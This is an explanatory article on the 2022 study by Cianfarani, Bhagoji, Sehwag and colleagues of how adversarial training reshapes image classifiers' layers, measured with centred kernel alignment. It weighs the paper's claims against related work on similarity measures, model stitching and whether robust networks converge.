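# How adversarial training changes a network's layers: the 2022 study by Cianfarani, Bhagoji, Sehwag and colleagues

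## The question, the networks and the similarity measure

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of a set of classes, such as cat, truck or frog. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make even a good classifier wrong. A picture altered in this way, within set limits, is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on adversarial examples that they keep generating against it during training. The resulting network withstands many attacks that would defeat an ordinary one, but it misclassifies more unaltered pictures, and much of its resistance does not carry over to pictures outside its training set.

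*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022) examines, layer by layer, how adversarial training changes a network. Its authors are Christian Cianfarani, Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng of the University of Chicago, and Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal of Princeton. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and Sehwag contributed equally. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The bibliography dblp dates Vikash Sehwag's Princeton doctoral thesis to 2023 and also lists his work on RobustBench (2021), a leaderboard for robust image classifiers, and JailbreakBench (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models. He later joined Sony AI and then Google DeepMind. In November 2025, while at DeepMind, he published *PropensityBench* with Udari Madhushani Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, a test of whether language models choose harmful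 tools under pressure.

### Adversarial training and the networks

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern what each layer computes. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$, $y$ for the correct class, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. Standard training looks for weights that make the average of $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ small. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

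$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x+\delta \,\in\, N(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that the images come from, $\delta$ is the alteration, and $N(x)$ is the set of altered images that the attacker may use. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most for each image, and the outer part chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

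The kind of alteration an attacker may make is the threat model. Most of the paper uses the one known as $\ell_\infty$, in which the attacker may change every pixel value but none by more than a fixed perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight steps. (Four other threat models, including artificial snow, come in for comparison.)

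Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD finds which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. Cianfarani and colleagues use 10 steps during training and 20 when they attack the finished networks. Because the attack is approximate, any robust accuracy they report (the share of adversarial examples classified correctly) is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

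The main experiments use Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. These networks are written WRN-28-N, for 28 layers and a width factor N; a higher N means more channels, and so more neurons, in each layer. Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training on all of ImageNet, a far larger collection, would have taken too much computation. The authors instead trained ordinary ResNets at 4/255 on two ten-class subsets of it: ImageNette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and ImageWoof, whose classes are dog breeds and harder to distinguish. All the findings therefore come from ten-class problems. For each robust network, the authors also trained a standard one on unaltered images only, with everything else the same.

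The accuracies of such a pair, two WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, set out the puzzle. "Clean" refers to unaltered images.

| Network | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 100.0% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 44.2% |

The standard network misclassifies every adversarial example, even those made from its training images. Adversarial training makes the network more robust but lowers its accuracy on clean test images by 7.3 percentage points. The robust network correctly classifies nearly all adversarial examples made from its training images, so it is evidently large enough to fit them, but it misclassifies more than half of those made from new images. Its accuracy on adversarial examples is 54 points lower for test images than for training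 images. On clean images, the gap is 12.4 points for the same network and 5.1 for the standard one. Robust overfitting, in which loss on unseen adversarial examples rises while loss on the training ones keeps falling, explains part of the 54-point gap.

The 44.2% figure needs some caution, because appendix tables in the September 2022 preprint by Cianfarani and colleagues give 46.3% and 48.9% for nominally the same set-up, a WRN-28-10 with adversarial training at 8/255. They do not explain the spread, which could come from separate training runs or from copies of the network saved at different times. The spread is nearly as large as the six-point difference between the narrowest and widest robust networks in one of those tables, so small differences in robust accuracy between the paper's networks are weak evidence, but it is far too small to account for the 54-point gap.

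Robust accuracies have risen a good deal since the 2022 study. *RobustBench* scores networks with AutoAttack, a demanding ensemble of attacks. The top score in an older copy of its CIFAR-10 table, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, was 71.07%. That network trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, which the networks in the 2022 study did not have. By June 2026 a larger network, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, held first place, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the best result is now above 71.07%.

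Two networks with the same architecture and the same training pictures end up behaving very differently. The accuracy figures in the table describe each network as a whole, so they don't show whether the difference is confined to the last few layers or runs through all of them. Finding out requires comparing the layers themselves.

### Centred kernel alignment

Layers are hard to compare neuron by neuron. Each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation, for every image, but the fifth neuron of one layer has no natural counterpart in another layer, which may not even have the same number of neurons. Two networks that start from different random weights can also learn the same features but represent them in different neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Cianfarani and colleagues use, avoids matching neurons by comparing how two layers arrange the same images. Layers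 are similar by this measure if images that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

The calculation starts by running the same $n$ images through both layers and recording each layer's activations in a table, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Each table is its layer's representation of the images. The first layer's table is $X$ and the second's is $Y$. Their rows must match, but they can have different numbers of columns.

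The next step is to centre each column by subtracting its average, so that every entry records how far a neuron's response to an image departs from its average response. Without this step, a large constant activation shared by all images would make any two layers look alike. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, write the same operation as multiplication by a matrix $H = I_n - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

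The next step is to form $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each is an $n \times n$ table with an entry for every pair of images. An entry is positive if the layer's activations depart from their average in the same direction for both images, and negative if they depart in opposite directions. Each product sums over the neurons, so the two tables are the same size even if the layers have different widths.

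The last step compares them. Treat each table as one long list of numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^\top),\, \mathrm{vec}(YY^\top)\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and "vec" for writing a table out as a list. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It cannot exceed 1, and it cannot fall below 0 because the numerator on the right is a sum of squares. The right-hand form gives the same number and is quicker to compute when there are more images than neurons.

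An example with three images and one neuron per layer shows how the similarity measure works. Suppose the first layer's activations for the three images are $X = (-1, 0, 1)$, which already average zero. With one neuron per layer, the formula reduces to the squared dot product of the two layers' activation columns, divided by the product of their squared lengths.

- Against $Y = (-2, 0, 2)$ the dot product is 4 and the squared lengths are 2 and 8, so CKA is 16/16 = 1. The second layer spaces the images in the same proportions, twice as far apart.
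- Against $Y = (-1, -1, 2)$ the dot product is 3 and the squared lengths are 2 and 6, so CKA is 9/12 = 0.75. The third image still stands at one end, but the layer no longer distinguishes the first from the second.
- Against $Y = (1, -2, 1)$ the dot product is 0, and so is CKA. The two images that were furthest apart now coincide.

As the first case shows, CKA ignores uniform scaling, because multiplying a whole layer by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. CKA also ignores rotation. If $Q$ is a rotation of the activation space, then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the table of image pairs does not change. Shuffling the neurons or flipping the sign of one leaves the score unchanged for the same reason. Comparing separately trained networks requires a measure that ignores these differences.

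Stretching a layer's activations unevenly changes its CKA score. Take a layer with two neurons, whose activations on three inputs are $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$, and multiply only the first neuron by ten. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.34, although each could be recovered exactly from the other. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so small but useful variation can have almost no effect on the score.

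Cianfarani and colleagues chose CKA over two other similarity measures, orthogonal Procrustes distance and SVCCA. Procrustes finds the rotation that best aligns one table of activations with another and measures the remaining difference. SVCCA reduces each layer to its main directions of variation and finds the combinations that correlate best. The researchers preferred CKA because rotating or scaling the activations doesn't change its result, because earlier work used it widely, and because they found it 10 times faster than Procrustes and 30 times faster than SVCCA. They also ran all three measures on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and each showed the same broad contrast between robust and standard training. CKA gave the most distinct pictures, which makes it convenient but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

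Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had already shown in 2021 that CKA barely changes when directions of variation that matter for accuracy are deleted from a representation. Cianfarani and colleagues answer that this result does not affect them because they never compare representations with directions removed. That answer seems inadequate, because two layers can differ in just those directions without any deletion and still score close to 1. A high CKA therefore does not rule out differences that matter to the classifier, though a low one is good evidence that two layers arrange images differently.

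### Reading the heatmaps

The authors compute CKA for every pair of layers. Holding all of a wide network's activations in memory is impractical, so they process the images in batches of 1,024 and go over the dataset three times to reduce random variation. They count every operation as a layer, including the pooling, activation and normalisation steps between the convolutions, so a network with "28 layers" has around 80 positions in their plots.

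The result is a square heatmap. Both axes run through the layers from input to output, and the brightness of each cell gives the CKA of one pair, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). When both axes show the same network on the same images, the two halves mirror each other and the diagonal is always bright because every layer matches itself, so only the cells off the diagonal are informative. A narrow bright band along the diagonal means that each layer resembles its neighbours and little else, so the arrangement of the images keeps changing through the network. A bright square on the diagonal, known as block structure, is a run of layers that resemble one another but not the rest. Brightness in the two corners farthest from the diagonal means that layers near the input and layers near the output arrange the images similarly.

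When each axis represents a different network, the grid loses its mirror symmetry. Even the diagonal may be dark, because the tenth layer of a robust network need not resemble the tenth layer of a standard one. The same kind of grid can also compare a single network's layers on clean and adversarial images, or one layer at different points in training.

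## Similarity between layers of the same network

For clean CIFAR-10 images, the heatmap of a standard WRN-28-10 has bright squares along its diagonal, the block structure described above. With everything else held constant, adversarial training reduces the contrast between those squares and their surroundings, which means that layers far apart in the network represent the images more similarly. Cianfarani and colleagues found the same change in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette and ImageWoof.

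Cianfarani and colleagues wrote in their September 2022 preprint that block structure "all but disappears". They changed this to "significantly fades" in the published text, although the published abstract still refers to a disappearance. The milder phrase fits their results better, because blocks remain faintly visible in networks trained with small perturbation budgets.

### Budget and width

To see what drives the change, the researchers compared nine robust networks, one for each combination of width factor (1, 4 or 8) and training budget (2/255, 8/255 or 16/255). Raising the budget made the blocks fainter until they vanished, and brightened the whole heatmap. Widening the network made the blocks slightly more visible, but hardly at all at the larger budgets. This effect is small given that going from width 1 to width 8 gives most convolutional layers about 64 times as many weights, because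 the numbers of input and output channels both grow eightfold.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy, produced the same long-range similarity between layers. Seven robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, including a much larger WRN-70-16, showed it too. In the ResNet-18 comparison, SVCCA and Procrustes distance also showed distant layers becoming more alike, so the finding does not depend on CKA. Networks trained only to cope with common corruptions, such as weather effects, differed much less from standard ones, so training on altered pictures is not enough by itself to produce the full effect.

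Some similarity between distant layers is normal in these architectures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) base one test in *ReSi*, their benchmark for similarity measures, on the expectation that neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones. They note that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, can break this pattern. ResNets are built around skip connections, but the standard and robust networks have the same ones, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference between them.

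### The capacity explanation

Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of a robust network are less specialised. They explain this by capacity, roughly how complex a task a network is large enough to learn. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith had linked block structure to large capacity relative to the task. Adversarial training sets a harder task, so a network of the same size has less capacity to spare, which would explain why its blocks fade. Cianfarani and colleagues also suspect that the weak differentiation between layers partly explains why robust networks are less accurate on clean images.

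Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith treated high similarity between layers as a sign of spare capacity, because they could remove some of the layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy. Cianfarani and colleagues, however, treat high similarity across the whole network as a sign that capacity is scarce. In the preprint's appendix, they write that larger budgets lower relative capacity while "inducing higher redundancy", but it isn't obvious why a network that is short of capacity should have redundant layers. Removing layers from a robust network and measuring the lost accuracy would test redundancy more directly than the heatmap does.

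The accuracy figures do not settle whether limited capacity explains the lack of block structure in robust networks. At a budget of 8/255, robust networks correctly classify 51% of adversarial training examples at width 1, 90% at width 4 and 98% at width 8. The width-8 network therefore has enough capacity to fit its training data, yet its heatmap looks much like those of the narrower networks. Limited capacity could still be the explanation if block structure requires far more capacity than fitting the data does. A standard network of width 1 fits 99.7% of its clean training images, but small standard networks do not show block structure on CIFAR-10 either. Robust networks of these sizes may never reach the capacity needed.

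In an appendix, Cianfarani and colleagues report that strong block structure appeared when they ran adversarial images through narrow standard networks, although those networks misclassify the images. This is harder to explain by the network's capacity or the task it had learned, because only the images had changed and the weights were the same. The researchers respond that this must be a different phenomenon from the blocks in wide, well-trained networks. They may be right, but then a block in a heatmap can't be taken as a measure of capacity without checking what produced it.

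The suggested link with clean accuracy has problems too. The researchers tried to support it by splitting CKA according to class. Writing $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ for the two tables of image pairs, and $y_i$ for the class of image $i$, the top of the CKA fraction divides into

$$\sum_{y_i = y_j} K_{ij}L_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{y_i \neq y_j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

The first sum covers pairs of images from the same class, and the second covers pairs from different classes. With ten equally common classes, only about one pair in ten falls in the first sum, but that sum still contributes a large part of the score. Its share grows with depth, probably because later layers group images of the same class together. The researchers expected robust networks to have a smaller same-class share, which would fit with their lower clean accuracy. The results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette matched this expectation.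 On ImageWoof, the set of dog breeds, the robust network had a much larger same-class share than the standard one, so the class-by-class account cannot explain the lost accuracy in general. The researchers left this discrepancy for future work.

A network's layers can be made very similar, as measured by CKA, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further towards a chosen CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Raising the CKA between all of its layers reduced accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%. They could also make the heatmap resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin with a similar loss of accuracy. They then trained ResNet-34s of two, four and five times the normal width to match the heatmap of the thin version. The blocks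 disappeared from the heatmaps, and accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at two times the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that ordinary training may not produce the same distortions. Their results therefore don't show that the contrast between standard and robust networks is an artefact, but they do mean we can't safely infer from a bright heatmap that similarity between layers is reducing the network's accuracy.

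### Dominant images

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced block structure to a small group of images that produce exceptionally large activations. They studied ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue scans. In the layers of a block, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation between images. Most images lay close to the middle of that direction, but a few lay orders of magnitude further out than the median image.

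In one training run, these dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. Plain blue rectangles activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did. When the researchers left the 10% most dominant images out of the CKA calculation, the blocks vanished in all three networks they examined. In one of those networks, leaving out 1% was enough.

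The reason lies in how CKA weights its directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of the first layer, scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the amount of variance it explains, with the same notation for the second layer. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

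The score weights each pair of directions, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. If each layer has one direction with far more variance than the rest, the score depends almost entirely on whether those two directions match.

Four images are enough to show the effect. Take three patterns of activation across them:

- $u = (-1, -1, -1, 3)$, which sets the fourth image apart from the rest
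- $v = (1, -1, 0, 0)$, which separates the first image from the second
- $w = (1, 1, -2, 0)$, which separates the third image from the first two

Each pattern averages zero, and the dot product of any two is zero. Suppose that one layer has two neurons with activations $k \cdot u$ and $v$, and another has two neurons with activations $k \cdot u$ and $w$. The layers treat the first three images in unrelated ways and agree only that the fourth is different. The number $k$ sets how strongly they respond to that difference. The squared lengths of $u$, $v$ and $w$ are 12, 2 and 6, so the formula gives

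$$\text{CKA} = \frac{144k^4}{\sqrt{(144k^4 + 4)(144k^4 + 36)}}$$

| Strength of the shared response, $k$ | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 |

At $k = 3$ the layers look almost identical because of a single image. Without that image, $u$ has the same value for every remaining image, so centring removes $u$ and CKA falls to 0 for any $k$. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on a larger scale when they left out the dominant images. An outlier can also lower CKA. Davari and colleagues proved that if two representations start out identical, moving one image far enough in only one of them reduces CKA to a value that is typically very small for a large dataset.

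If a few images produce the blocks, the blocks may fade only because adversarial training stops those images from dominating. Several other changes to training have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues weakened the blocks by randomly altering the colours of training images, and removed them by penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. The penalty did not reduce accuracy or change the size of the network or the images it had to classify. So blocks can disappear even when a network is not short of capacity, which weakens the inference that fading blocks mean the network is using more of its capacity.

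Dominant images could also explain the other half of the finding. If a few images stood out in every layer of a robust network, its whole heatmap would be bright, even if the layers represented the other images very differently. The SVCCA result is some evidence against this. SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, so one strong direction affects it less than it affects CKA, yet SVCCA still showed more similarity between distant layers in the robust ResNet-18. This evidence is limited because SVCCA keeps only enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, and a sufficiently dominant direction could leave few others. Recomputing the heatmaps of the wide robust networks without their most dominant images would take little computation and be a much more decisive test.

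### Clean and adversarial images in the same network

Cianfarani and colleagues also ran clean images and adversarial versions of them through the same network, and measured how much each layer's representations differed between the two.

In standard networks, the similarity score between clean and adversarial images starts high and falls to near zero by the final layer. It stays high through some of the early layers, up to a third of them on ImageNette and ImageWoof. In robust networks, it stays high almost throughout and drops only in the last ten layers or so. Networks trained against four of the five threat models, all except artificial snow, showed the same broad agreement.

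In robust networks, the similarity between representations of clean and adversarial images drops in the last layers, so the researchers overstate their result when they describe the two sets in their introduction as "indistinguishable" by similarity measures. The representations must differ somewhat by those layers, because robust networks misclassify far more adversarial test images than clean ones. The drop was larger in wider robust networks, which Cianfarani and colleagues take as a sign that those networks have enough capacity to represent clean and adversarial images differently.

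Cianfarani and colleagues call the high similarity in the early layers of standard networks surprising, and conclude that these layers are robust to adversarial changes even without adversarial training. Neither claim seems right. The alterations are tiny, at most about 3% of a pixel's range on CIFAR-10 and half that on the other two datasets. Comparing the clean and altered pixels directly would already give a CKA close to 1. The first few layers make fairly simple local calculations on those pixels, so their scores should also start near 1.

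Much of the pattern of similarities between images in a network's early layers also comes from the raw images. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two ResNet-18s by adding separate random noise to every weight of a trained one. With 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these two noisy networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. When the researchers subtracted the part of each layer's pattern that they could predict from the similarity of the raw images, the scores fell to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect.

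Davari and colleagues give a similar warning. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one left untrained. The early layers of these networks had relatively high CKA with each other, although their filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification. High CKA between early layers is therefore close to the default result and weak evidence about what those layers have learned.

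The early layers of a standard network cannot be filtering out the attack either. Each layer computes its output from what earlier layers pass on, so whatever changes the classification must have come through the early layers. An adversarial change can be small enough there to barely affect CKA, and later layers then amplify it.

The later layers provide the more informative comparison. With alterations limited to the same budget, the effect grows through the standard network until the original arrangement is gone, but stays small in the robust network until near the end. This is consistent with adversarial training, which requires the network to give a clean image and its altered version the same label. The measurement also shows that robust networks contain the disturbance through most of their depth, rather than only correcting for it in the final layers.

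### The same patterns in contrastive learning

A separate group found both patterns with other training methods. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They compared ordinary supervised training with contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give two edited copies of one picture similar representations, and with a version of contrastive learning that also uses labels. Under all three methods, adversarial training made distant layers more alike and brought clean and adversarial representations close together. Larger budgets strengthened both effects. This extends the finding beyond ten-class problems and supervised learning, but the group also used CKA, so the doubts about that measure remain.

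The one exception was a network that the group trained adversarially only in the label-free contrastive stage, before training a classifier on top in the ordinary way. The similarity between its clean and adversarial representations dipped in the middle of the network. Retraining the whole network on labelled adversarial examples reduced the dip and made the network more robust.

The same retraining noticeably increased the similarity between distant layers, and accuracy rose on both clean and adversarial images. In this case, then, more similarity between layers did not come with the lower clean accuracy it is suspected of causing. The extra labels may well be responsible for the gain in accuracy, as Ghofrani and colleagues suggest.

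## Similarity between different networks

### Standard and robust networks

A standard and a robust network represent clean images very differently, even with the same architecture and the same training pictures. Cianfarani and colleagues compared the layers of one with the layers of the other on CIFAR-10, ImageNette and ImageWoof, and found low CKA on all three. In their preprint's appendix, Cianfarani and colleagues give figures for the last layer before the classifier, in WRN-28-10 networks trained with different $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

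| Training budget (approximate) | CKA with the standard network | CKA with the robust network trained at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 4/255 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 12/255 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 16/255 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Even the smallest budget, 2/255, makes a large difference. By this measure, the network trained at 2/255 is as far from the standard network as from one trained at 12/255.

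Networks that start from different random weights also differ somewhat, so these scores need a baseline. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) provide one for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. In the layer before the classifier, two standard networks with different starting weights had a CKA of 0.97 and two robust ones had 0.94, but a robust and a standard network had only 0.54. Random variation explains little of this gap. Nanda and colleagues used a different threat model, $\ell_2$ with a budget of 1, for which Cianfarani and colleagues report 0.26 in their wider networks. The exact values seem to depend on the set-up, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

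### Stitching standard and robust networks together

One network may be able to use another's layers even when their CKA is low. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested this by model stitching. They took the front of one trained network and the back of another, froze both, and trained a small layer between them. This layer applies the same linear map, plus a constant, to the channels at every position in the image. If the combined network works, the back can use what the front produces.

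Balogh and Jelasity's main experiments used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which could be joined at eight places. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 90.7%. The two main robust networks had clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2%, and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1%. When the stitching layer was trained for clean accuracy, the combined network's clean accuracy was at least about as high as that of the less accurate of the two networks it joined. This held at every layer, whichever network came first.

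Both results can hold because CKA counts variation that is irrelevant to the classes, while a stitching layer can discard it. Suppose four images belong to two classes, and two layers have two neurons each. The first neuron in both layers has activations $c = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, which separate the classes. The second neuron varies twice as much but is unrelated to the classes, with activations $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ in one layer and $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ in the other. The formula gives a CKA of 16/272, or 0.06, because the strongest variation in one layer is unrelated to the strongest variation in the other. A stitching layer can pass on the first neuron's activations and set the second's to zero, and a classifier that relies on the first neuron will still get all four images right.

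Robust accuracy is harder to preserve. If a small change to the pixels can flip a neuron in the front network, the stitching layer can't pass on a reliable signal. When the early layers came from a standard network and the later ones from a robust network, robust accuracy vanished if the two were joined after the first few layers. With the order reversed, it survived only if they were joined near the output.

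Part of that loss came from the stitching layer. When Balogh and Jelasity cut a robust network and rejoined it to itself, a stitching layer trained on clean images made the network much less robust if the join was in the first half. It also raised clean accuracy above the original network's at almost every join. They therefore repeated the experiments, training the stitching layer adversarially. Two robust networks could then be joined without losing clean or robust accuracy, but a standard and a robust network generally could not. When the front layers came from a standard network, the joined network was somewhat robust only if the join was very close to the input. In the hardest cases, training the stitching layer on adversarial examples alone produced a network that put most images in a single class, which gives about 10% accuracy when there are ten equally common classes.

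The exception was again a robust front joined to a standard back in the last few layers. Balogh and Jelasity think this works because both networks have sorted the images into ten clusters by then, so the stitching layer only has to match one set of clusters to the other. They supported this by stitching together networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and found that the last layers were still interchangeable. Success near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned similar features. The failures in earlier layers are more informative and fit with the low CKA. Beyond the first few layers, a standard network no longer provides the features that a robust classifier needs. The same patterns appeared with other architectures, including WRN-28-10, and with other datasets.

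### Whether robust networks converge

If adversarial training makes networks less like standard ones, it might also make them more like each other. Cianfarani and colleagues compared WRN-28 networks of every width from 1 to 10. Robust networks of different widths were very similar in their early layers and diverged in the last of their three main groups of layers. Standard networks showed the opposite pattern. Early layers often have high CKA similarity anyway, but those of the standard networks here did not, so adversarial training does seem to have an effect. The researchers suggest that extra width may be of little use in the early layers of a robust network. Training one with narrow early layers and wide late ones would test this directly.

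Jones et al. (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, made the much broader claim that different architectures converge on similar representations as they become more robust. They also argued that ordinary photographs make networks seem more similar than they are, because features occur together. For example, if one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, both respond to the same photographs.

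Jones et al. used image inversion to separate the features a network uses from those that merely accompany them. They started with a picture from a different class than the target image and altered it until one network represented the two almost identically. The altered picture should then contain the features of the target that this network uses, but not the others. If a second network relies on different features, it will represent the altered picture differently from the target. By this measure, different architectures were much less alike than earlier work had suggested, but their similarity increased with robustness.

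Nanda and colleagues independently developed a similar test. They found pairs of images that one network represents almost identically, ran both images through a second network, and used CKA to measure how similarly the second network represented them. A high score means the second network is insensitive to the same differences between images as the first.

| Pair of ResNet-18s | Ordinary CKA | Shared-invariance score, in each direction |
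|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Two robust | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One robust, one standard | 0.54 | 0.51 and 0.41 |

Ordinary CKA makes the two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones, but the invariance test shows that the robust pair has far more in common. In the mixed pair, the standard network shared more of the robust network's invariances (0.51) than the robust network shared of the standard network's (0.41). Jones et al. also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks.

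This convergence has limits. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one robust network would treat as identical and the other as different, the score for the robust pair fell below 0.1. Networks trained with different robust training methods also shared fewer invariances than two networks trained with the same method. However, Ghofrani and colleagues found that adversarial training made supervised and contrastive networks more alike.

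Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the convergence claim more widely in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They compared up to seven architectures on each of three datasets, using $\ell_2$ training and four similarity measures, including CKA. With ordinary images, similarity rose with robustness on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures, which compares each image's nearest neighbours, showed a significant relationship. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

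The CIFAR-10 result does not clearly refute convergence, because the networks varied so much in quality. At the largest budget, their clean accuracy ranged from 57% to 86%. The standard networks ranged from 81% to 94%, so some were well below the 95% of the standard WRN-28-10 in the 2022 study. Poor training could have hidden some convergence. On the 100-class subset, similarity was already high, so it had less room to rise.

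The finding about predictions is a more serious problem for the idea that one robust network can represent all of them. Klabunde and colleagues found that, on ordinary images, robust networks predicted the same class as each other less often than standard networks did. Robust networks make more mistakes, which gives them more opportunities to disagree, but the differences in accuracy did not require agreement to be this low. On ImageNet, three of the four measures gave higher similarity for images on which two robust networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

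Robust networks can have similar representations and still make different predictions. Most of this disagreement seems to arise in the final classification layer. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the frozen representations. The networks then agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones, except in pairs that included a weak ResNet-18. They also lost some clean accuracy and robustness.

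### Five threat models

Cianfarani and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against four threat models other than $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The JPEG attack changes the image's compressed encoding. The Gabor attack adds striped noise and tunes its parameters to make the network misclassify the image. The Snow attack covers parts of the image with artificial snowfall, placed to increase the network's error as much as possible.

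The preprint gives each network's accuracy on test images, both clean and under the attack it was trained to resist:

| Attack used in training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 86.4% | 46.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 86.5% | 45.8% |
| JPEG | 25 | 84.7% | 45.5% |
| Gabor | 75 | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Snow | 2 | 90.2% | 67.4% |

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ networks were about as similar to each other as two networks trained against the same threat model. The JPEG network resembled the $\ell_\infty$ one more than the Gabor or Snow networks did, which makes sense because the JPEG attack also limits the largest single change, but in the image's JPEG encoding rather than its pixels. Surprisingly, the Snow network was most similar to the Gabor one, although snowfall and stripes look very different. The researchers take this as a sign that a single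 network might be able to learn to resist both attacks.

The similarity between the Gabor-trained and Snow-trained networks is hard to interpret because the Gabor attack was weak. It lowered the Gabor-trained network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the researchers give no figure for a standard network under the same attack, so it isn't clear how much resistance the training added. Gabor and Snow training also reduced clean accuracy the least. The two networks might resemble each other simply because these attacks constrain a network less during training than the other three do.

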